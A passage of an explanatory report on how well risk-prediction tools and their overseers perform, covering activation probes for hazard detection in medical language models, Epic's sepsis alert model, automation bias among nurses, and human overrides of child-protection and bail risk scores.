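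Basu and colleagues did not calculate a margin for their hazards, so their results can't show how much of the gap is a threshold problem. A result on medical exam questions suggests that the probe's advantage could be small for those hazards too. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, to detect wrong answers to exam questions. The probes did no better than the probability the models gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

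### Two sources of cases

A probe could also do well on the 400 cases just by recognising which ones a physician had written. Hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases (66%) but only 12 of the 200 real messages (6%). AUROC compares each dangerous case with each harmless one and counts a tie as half, so a probe that gave every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0 would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

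| Dangerous case | Harmless case | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Real message | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | 24,816 |
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | 4,488 |
| Real message | Real message | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | 1,128 |
| Real message | Physician-written | 12 × 68 = 816 | 0 |
| Total | | 36,864 | 30,432 |

This rule would reach an AUROC of 30,432 / 36,864, or about 0.83, without using any information about danger. It would also classify 320 of the 400 cases correctly, more than the model's own answers did.

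Reporting the probe's results separately for each source would show how much this matters. Basu and colleagues do this for the models' answers (Qwen flagged 62 of 132 hazards in the physician-written cases and 3 of 12 in the real messages) but not for the probe. The published AUROC of 0.982 still sets some limits. It means that the probe ranked a harmless case above a hazardous one in the equivalent of about 660 pairs. Even if all of those errors came from comparisons among physician-written cases, the AUROC for those cases would be about 0.93, so the source cannot explain all of the probe's performance. But if they all came from comparisons among real messages, which are what a working system would receive, the AUROC for those messages would be only about 0.71.

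The results by layer are another reason for caution. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal may lie in the choice of words. In the logic experiment, by contrast, probes were close to guessing in the first few layers and improved through the middle of the network, as one would expect if the model were working out the answer. Villuri and colleagues also tested a probe without the premises, and it still reached 0.82 because some false conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. No similar check exists for the hazard probe. A simple classifier trained on the text alone would be a useful comparison, because if it matched the probe, the model's activations would add nothing.

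Probes can also depend on the dataset in ways that are harder to identify. When Mishra and colleagues tested their exam probes on medical specialties absent from training, AUROC fell by only about 0.03. On two other collections of medical questions it fell by 0.12 and 0.21, and differences in question format did not explain the drop.

### From the case text to the chosen letter

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of mixed sources. Its first author also led the replication of the ChatGPT Health test. The study used the same 60 vignettes and three small open models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B from Google and Qwen3-8B. The main comparison kept the patient's message the same and varied only whether instructions to choose a letter followed it.

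The researchers trained probes to identify the 28 cases in which emergency care was an acceptable answer. They measured the signal over the patient's message and at the last position before the model's answer. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for when the model had to answer with a letter and the second is for when it answered in free text.

| Model | AUROC over the patient's message | AUROC just before the answer |
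|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

Urgency was easy to detect in the model's representation of the patient's message but harder to detect at the point where the model chose its answer. The drop was statistically significant for the two larger models. The agreement between formats in the first column is less informative than it looks, because these models process text from beginning to end and instructions that come after the message cannot affect how they represent it.

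A near-chance probe result, like the one for Qwen3-8B, is weak evidence that a model lacks the information being probed for. When forced to answer with a letter, the model still chose an acceptable level of care in 45 of the 60 cases, whereas always choosing care within 24–48 hours would have been acceptable in 38. Some information about urgency must therefore have influenced its choice, even though the probe could not find it at that position. The probe examined only one layer, and it read the activations through a sparse autoencoder that failed to reproduce about a third of the original signal.

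Gemma 3 4B was right in 72% of cases when it answered in free text but only 55% when it answered with a letter, while the 12B version did better with a letter, by 82% to 72%. Qwen3-8B also did somewhat better with a letter, but the difference could easily be chance. Much of the 4B model's problem was the layout of the answer key, since shuffling which letter stood for which level of care raised its accuracy to 70%. The clinical content was the same throughout, so this model's poor score with the original letters was partly a failure to turn its assessment into a choice.

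### What a readable signal proves

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about danger. This is a weaker finding than it may seem, because the text usually describes the danger. A model that has just read "I took twenty of his tablets" will have some trace of those words in its activations, whether or not it has assessed how dangerous that is. The probe also cannot show that the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change this information in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

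Such experiments have given mixed results. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues altered the features associated with the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answer letters changed. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could partly recognise these errors, but 29 ways of pushing the activations in a corrective direction produced no improvement. Erasing the direction associated with the errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas erasing random directions did not. The signal therefore seems to overlap with something the model uses to answer, which may be why it is hard to change without causing damage.

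Where a signal appears in a model's layers can also help show whether the model registered a hazard. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined models that had to report a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from medical images. Two models missed almost every case, although probes detected the condition in their activations with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. In the failing models the signal was strongest in the early layers and faded towards the output, whereas in the successful models it was strongest in the late layers. This is consistent with the failing models detecting the finding but not carrying it through to the answer. However, the signal was also weaker in the failing models, so they may not have registered the finding well.

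### Larger models

The triage models in these probe studies have at most 12 billion parameters. Developers of the leading commercial models do not give outside users access to the activations needed for probing, so most evidence about stronger models comes from what they write.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1 to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. This gap was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one. Mentioning the correct step is also a lenient test of whether a model recognised it, since a model can list that step among several without judging it to be the best.

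Other tests show a similar pattern. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) followed simulated patients over time and found that models were much better at recognising evidence than at inferring the patient's state or choosing the next action. The models tested included Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Those that recognised evidence best did not reliably act best (a rank correlation of 0.37). *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports that, among models that draw on retrieved documents, larger ones (up to 32 billion parameters) often acknowledged a danger explicitly without changing what they did. Its probe of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B predicted dangerous answers with only 64.5% accuracy. Greater size does not seem to remove the gap between recognition and action, but these studies cannot show whether large models also register dangers that they never mention.

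### A separate warning for the overseer

A probe could be useful even if nobody can use it to correct the model. Basu and colleagues suggest running one alongside the model as an independent monitor. If the model told a patient to wait but the probe's score was high, the system would send the case to a nurse. The nurse would then have a reason, absent from the written answer, to doubt the model's advice.

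The value of this warning depends on how well the probe detects the hazards that the model misses, which the published results do not show. As with the headache question, many alarms would be false because hazards are rare. At the 6% rate in the real messages, nearly two-thirds would be false even if the probe had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Someone would also have to set the cutoff for each place the probe is used. Mishra and colleagues found that raw probe scores were severely miscalibrated, so a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance of being right.

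Other warnings that don't require access to a model's activations may work as well. In Liu's study, a probe that predicted whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.72 on held-out questions from the original set and 0.61 on a separate test set. Asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how far its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.80 on the original set. This takes ten times as much computation, but a hospital could do it with a closed commercial model. The nurse would also see the conflicting answers, whereas a probe's score doesn't indicate which hazard to look for.

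## Hospital alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Many hospitals use software that warns of patients who may be getting worse. It reads measurements and orders in the electronic record, and it often looks for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) states that sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States, and cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

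An early warning could save lives, but only if staff learn something new from it and still have time to act. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics for sepsis, a correct alert about possible sepsis usually changes nothing, so its value of information is close to zero.

### How a sepsis score works

A designer first needs a definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to thousands of old records. Researchers often use Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. The computer cannot detect suspicion directly, so it uses recorded actions that suggest it, typically antibiotics and an order for a culture, a test that tries to grow microbes from blood or another fluid.

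The designer then chooses inputs from the record, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, and fits a model to data from past patients. The software recalculates the model's score, here from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. A score of 60 does not necessarily mean a 60% risk. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert.

Under this definition, a patient counts as septic only if clinicians eventually tested and treated her for infection. If the score flags a patient whose sepsis everyone misses, an evaluation records a false alarm, even though that alert could have helped most. Live alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis used to judge the alert.

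### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the medical record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company developed its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which uses logistic regression, the same basic method as the probes described earlier.

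In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had claimed. At an alert threshold of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

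Part of the disagreement with Epic was over the definition of sepsis, because the company had used billing codes to identify septic patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls the definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

### Clinicians' suspicion as an input

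The first model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a feverish patient at 2:00 and orders blood tests, then orders antibiotics at 2:30. The software takes in the antibiotic order, and the score crosses the alert threshold at 2:45. The patient meets the definition of sepsis at 4:00. An ordinary evaluation would credit the model with 75 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had acted before the alert appeared. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

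Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers treated the first of these orders as a sign that the clinician had recognised the danger, and calculated the sepsis model's accuracy with and without the scores produced after that order.

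| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, the model was no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly the same proportion as among all patients. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the researchers excluded scores after a blood culture order alone, but only to 0.61 when they excluded scores after a fluid order alone. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the larger drop is consistent with the score depending on their suspicion. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the model's data may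 unintentionally encode that suspicion.

Label leakage probably does not explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Much of the decline may therefore be due to having less information early in a hospital stay. The method could also lower the AUROC for early predictions. It used the highest score before each cutoff, and patients with sepsis typically met the definition 5 hours after admission, whereas those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. A longer stay gives a patient more chances to reach a high score, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

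A first order is also an imperfect sign of recognition, because a doctor may order a lactate test without having decided that the patient has sepsis. An alert could then still speed up the antibiotics. But when the researchers excluded only scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55.

Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the score. It compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Greater awareness of sepsis could have led staff to diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients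 did not receive antibiotics sooner with the model.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Medicines and procedures are still inputs, so clinicians' decisions can affect the score. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

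Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
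| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first suspicious order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before that order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

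The original version did worse than the new one at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when scores after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate were excluded, so most of its accuracy does not depend on orders that reveal clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The warning times exclude the 40% of septic patients who received no alert in time.

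The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in the first hour without a blood count, because the score is unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 10 to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting Michigan's excluded patients as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The alerts were live during the study, so they could have influenced the orders that define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. They also retrained it locally, and its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. They describe this discrimination as good in their abstract, but the figure depends heavily on which patients the study includes. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and many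 of these patients were presumably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A similar effect may have raised the figures for Emory and MetroHealth, where half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not significantly decline when they excluded scores after clinicians had recognised sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, this was true when they excluded scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is hard to interpret because a measure of how often alerts are correct improved at the same time. The mix of patients in the comparison may have changed.

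Warning times also depend on the point they are measured from. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The model at Mass General Brigham gave a median warning of 3.4 hours before the equivalent point, at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity. Such a warning might therefore arrive after a good clinician would have begun treatment. However, clinicians reading cases for a survey may be more alert to sepsis than they would be on a busy ward.

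Wong, Currey and colleagues note that reported accuracy has generally been better for competing systems such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch than for Epic's new version. Dutta and colleagues caution that differences between patient groups make direct comparisons difficult. Neither 2026 study measured whether the new version reduces deaths.

### Alerts per true case

Even an accurate score produces many false alarms when sepsis is uncommon. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 4% have sepsis, and a score with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 24 of the 40 septic patients and 96 of the 960 others. Staff receive 120 alerts, or five for each true case:

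alerts per true case = (true alerts + false alerts) / true alerts = (24 + 96) / 24 = 5

If only 1% of the patients had sepsis, the same score would catch 6 cases and raise 99 false alarms, or 17.5 alerts per case caught. Lowering the threshold in the original example might raise sensitivity to 80% but cut specificity to 80%. The score would then catch 8 more septic patients and raise 96 more false alarms, or 12 for each additional patient caught.

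These figures assume that every true alert is useful. If staff had already begun treating 16 of the 24 septic patients, only 8 alerts, or 1 in 15, would identify a patient they had not already recognised.

Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A nurse may need only a few minutes to check a patient, while a missed case can be fatal. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% of flagged patients should have sepsis. Using 60% as a decision threshold would imply that a missed case is less harmful than a false alarm, which is implausible. Such a strict target makes more sense as protection against alert fatigue, in which staff see so many false alarms that they start to ignore all alerts. A false alarm would also do more harm if it led to needless antibiotics.

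The example counts at most one alert per patient, but the software recalculates the score throughout a hospital stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint covering 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version ran silently without local retraining. When they counted each hospitalisation once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. They then checked every hour whether the highest recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

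Other researchers found a smaller difference. When they evaluated individual predictions, Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues reported 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Local retraining may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so giving higher scores in the first hours, when sepsis is most common, did not raise the model's average accuracy.

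Hospitals can mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting because it reduces the number of alerts, though it does not make the remaining ones more accurate. In the Boston data, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the average AUROC to 0.53. An early alert could block later ones just before sepsis began. The lower AUROC may overstate the harm, because an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false even if it prompts a nurse to watch the patient closely. But if the nurse dismisses the early alert, muting blocks a later one that might have changed her mind.

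### The Ohio State experiment

Evaluating the score alone cannot show how a nurse will respond to it. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied this with 450 nursing students at Ohio State University, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. The participants monitored patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

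Each participant assessed ten patients and always saw their demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The help from AI varied between four conditions:

- no AI help
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations marking data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Ohio State University's announcement of the results, reports that more accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. The announcement does not explain the scale, but the share of correct answers cannot fall by more than 100%. Errors may have more than doubled, or participants may have become more concerned about the stable patients than about those in danger.

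The annotations were meant to explain the AI's assessment, but they had little influence on participants' concern. Performance fell sharply when the prediction was wrong, even if the annotations did not support it. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

This is fairly strong evidence of automation bias, because participants could see evidence against the prediction, and the condition without AI showed how people judged similar cases. It also casts doubt on whether overseers will catch errors when the system displays its reasons. A different display, such as one that showed the evidence before the prediction, might have worked better, but the experiment does not appear to have tested this.

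The results are less informative about experienced staff because only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, though the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. Participants also rated their concern in a simulation, without other duties or a patient they could examine. Because the researchers deliberately included bad predictions, the results do not show how often a hospital's system would mislead its staff.

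### Testing people and algorithms together

Morey and colleagues argue that developers should test people and the algorithm together, on cases where the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly, an approach they call Joint Activity Testing. In their experiment, neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case. A good team would rely on whichever was right, but testing each separately cannot show whether people do that.

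The range of test cases matters because an average can hide failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a good prediction improves performance by 55 units and a bad one worsens it by 100. If one prediction in ten is bad, the average is still a gain of 39.5 units. A test with few bad predictions would make the system look helpful even though human oversight had failed in the cases where patients depended on it. Including middling predictions helps show whether performance declines gradually or collapses once the algorithm is slightly wrong.

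A hospital needs accuracy studies, such as those of the Epic model, to learn how often the score is wrong, and joint tests to learn what its nurses do when that happens. It could run the joint test before switching on any alerts, using records of past patients for whom the score had been right, uncertain or badly wrong. Patients with sepsis and low scores would be especially important to include. At 60% sensitivity, four in ten septic patients never trigger an alert, and their safety depends on whether a nurse who sees a low score still acts on the other signs.

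## Risk scores in child protection and bail decisions

A nurse who acts on signs that a score missed is making the kind of exception the psychologist Paul Meehl described in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The broken leg is decisive, but such facts are too rare for a formula's designers to include them all.

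In the same example, an observer may also override the formula wrongly by treating a mild cold as if it were a broken leg and predicting that the man will stay at home. If he usually goes out with a cold, she will make more mistakes than the formula does. The value of letting people override a score therefore depends on how often the exceptions they see are real. Researchers have studied this among call workers at a child protection agency and judges who decide on bail.

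### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When somebody reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. The worker has discretion over the rest, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of reports. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a score from 1 to 20 to help with these decisions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated predictive model in child protection.

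The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score reflects the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The model uses earlier reports to the agency, the child's birth record, and records from the courts, the jail and other county services. It does not use race. It covers everyone named in the report, including parents, other members of the household and the alleged perpetrator. Each child in the home gets a score, but the worker sees only the highest. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of harm. But the score predicts removal, which is a court's response to harm, and a child can be harmed without anyone reporting it.

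The score draws only on records that the worker can look up herself, but it gives her a consistent way to weigh hundreds of pieces of data that she may not have time to read. The caller may also tell her something that changes the risk but is not yet in the records, for example that a violent father moved out last month.

The rules make high scores harder to override than low ones. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A worker needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close such a report without an investigation. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen shows a recommendation not to investigate, but the worker can order an investigation without special approval. Workers do not learn what later happens to the families, so they have little chance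 to find out whether their overrides were right.

The tool was still in use in September 2026, according to the county's page. The county has revised it several times and began using a third version in July 2019.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To judge an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, but the decision itself often makes that impossible to observe. The table shows this problem for bail, where a risk score is used to recommend releasing or detaining a defendant before trial.

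| Score recommends | Judge decides | Would the defendant offend if released? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Observed |
| Release | Detain (override) | Unknown |
| Detain | Release (override) | Observed |
| Detain | Detain | Unknown |

Researchers have outcomes, or labels, only for the people whom judges released, which they call the selective-labels problem. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score may have prevented a crime or jailed a harmless person, and the records look the same in both cases.

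Comparing the released defendants does not solve the problem. Suppose judges release the high-scoring defendants who seem calm and have a job, and few of them offend. We can infer little from this about the high-scoring defendants who stayed in jail, because the judges had reasons to treat the two groups differently.

Child protection has a similar problem. When the county closes a case, the child remains at home, and a later report may reveal that she was in danger. But if nobody makes another report, the decision looks correct whether or not she was safe. An investigation can also lead to the removal that the score is supposed to predict.

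### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers see how people respond to wrong scores in real cases. Some of the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of the true values, so its scores could leave out parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool was introduced. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

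Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports that met the high-risk criterion under the corrected scores.

However, workers did not simply follow the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports for which it was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They also investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled "mandatory", compared with 57% of those given this label by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no such clear tendency to correct scores that were too high, so they were better at catching underestimated risks than overestimated ones.

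De-Arteaga and colleagues avoid part of the selective-labels problem by judging decisions against the corrected score, which they can calculate whether or not anyone investigated. Agreement with that score does not prove that a decision was right for the child, so they also looked at what investigators found. Among investigated reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so this is useful independent evidence, although it cannot show what an investigation would have found in the reports that workers closed.

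The study is good evidence that people can protect a system against faulty data, but it does not show that workers recognised the fault. A worker who read the family's records and formed her own view would have made many of the same decisions without noticing anything odd about the score. The errors were also not broken legs in Meehl's sense, because the missing facts were ones the formula was designed to use, and workers could find them in the original records. These workers had learned to make the decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired later might rely on the score more.

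### Overrides and racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the Allegheny tool would have made alone. The county later told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent them a better set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations for 35,697 children. The table gives the corrected shares of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where it could choose whether to investigate.

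| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that workers used their discretion to reduce a disparity in the algorithm. However, the hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of about 59% of children across both groups, compared with about 47% for workers with the tool. A stricter cutoff might have produced a different gap, so the table does not isolate the effect of human judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues also object that the county never intended the tool to decide alone.

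In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. The new data in the correction reversed this result too, with 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for workers using it. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer claim that either is better. They also warn that an investigation can affect the outcomes used to measure accuracy. This comparison does not remove the selective-labels problem.

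A measure based on the tool's own target may also be unfair to workers, who are often answering a different question. In an article about the research, GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This may be sound judgement about whether the child is safe now. But an old prison term could still help to predict removal over the next two years, and for that purpose the worker might be wrong to ignore it. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's target to scoring players at a game they are not playing. A related paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), examines workers' practices and what they wanted from such tools.

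In the most recent evaluation, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not yet have it. They examined 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. Among the highest-risk reports, it shrank by 6.0 points, or 65%. The overall gap later began to widen again, but the reduction among the highest-risk reports lasted.

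Rittenhouse and colleagues think the high-risk default mattered because it limited the effect of individual workers' biases. Their evidence therefore supports restricting discretion, whereas Cheng and colleagues' results support keeping it. The findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Workers using the tool may treat families more equally than either the workers or the tool would alone.

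The county could narrow the gap by missing more dangers or investigating more harmless families, so a smaller gap is not necessarily good for children. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated both kinds of error. They counted a missed danger when the county closed a report and a child in that report entered foster care within six months. They counted an investigation as unnecessary if it confirmed no allegation.

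| Share of all neglect reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed danger, Black children | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Missed danger, white children | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Unnecessary investigation, Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Unnecessary investigation, white children | 21.7% | 17.8% |

Both errors became less common for both groups. Unnecessary investigations rose over the same period among the abuse reports the county had to investigate, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. But these measures only approximate what would have happened under a different decision. A child whose abuse never came to light would not count as a missed danger, and an investigation might help a family without confirming an allegation. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool.

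Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises another evaluation, in which Stanford researchers working for the county compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from between October 2019 and March 2021. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but this change was not statistically significant. Investigated children also became 20% less likely to have a case opened for services. This simple comparison over time does not show that the score caused the fall, because the rate also fell by 18% for abuse reports, where the score played no part in the decision to investigate.

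The strongest design comes from Colorado, where researchers randomised workers' access to a different score. *Better Together?* (2025) found that access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, it also reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Hospital records can reveal an injury whether or not the agency investigated, so this outcome is less vulnerable to the selective-labels problem. The results suggest that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation. The experiment is the best evidence in child protection for combining a formula with human knowledge of the case, although only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black.

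### Judges who override a bail score

The evidence on bail is less favourable to human discretion. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2025 with the same main findings.

The city's algorithm gives each defendant one score for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. Both run from 1 to 6, and the algorithm recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrests. The inputs include age, criminal history and the current charges. Judges may override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

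Suppose a judge detains more people than the algorithm recommends, and fewer of those she releases commit misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). She may be better at recognising risk, or only stricter. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

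A positive result means that the judge's decisions led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. Records show the misconduct rate under the judge's decisions but not under the algorithm's, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained.

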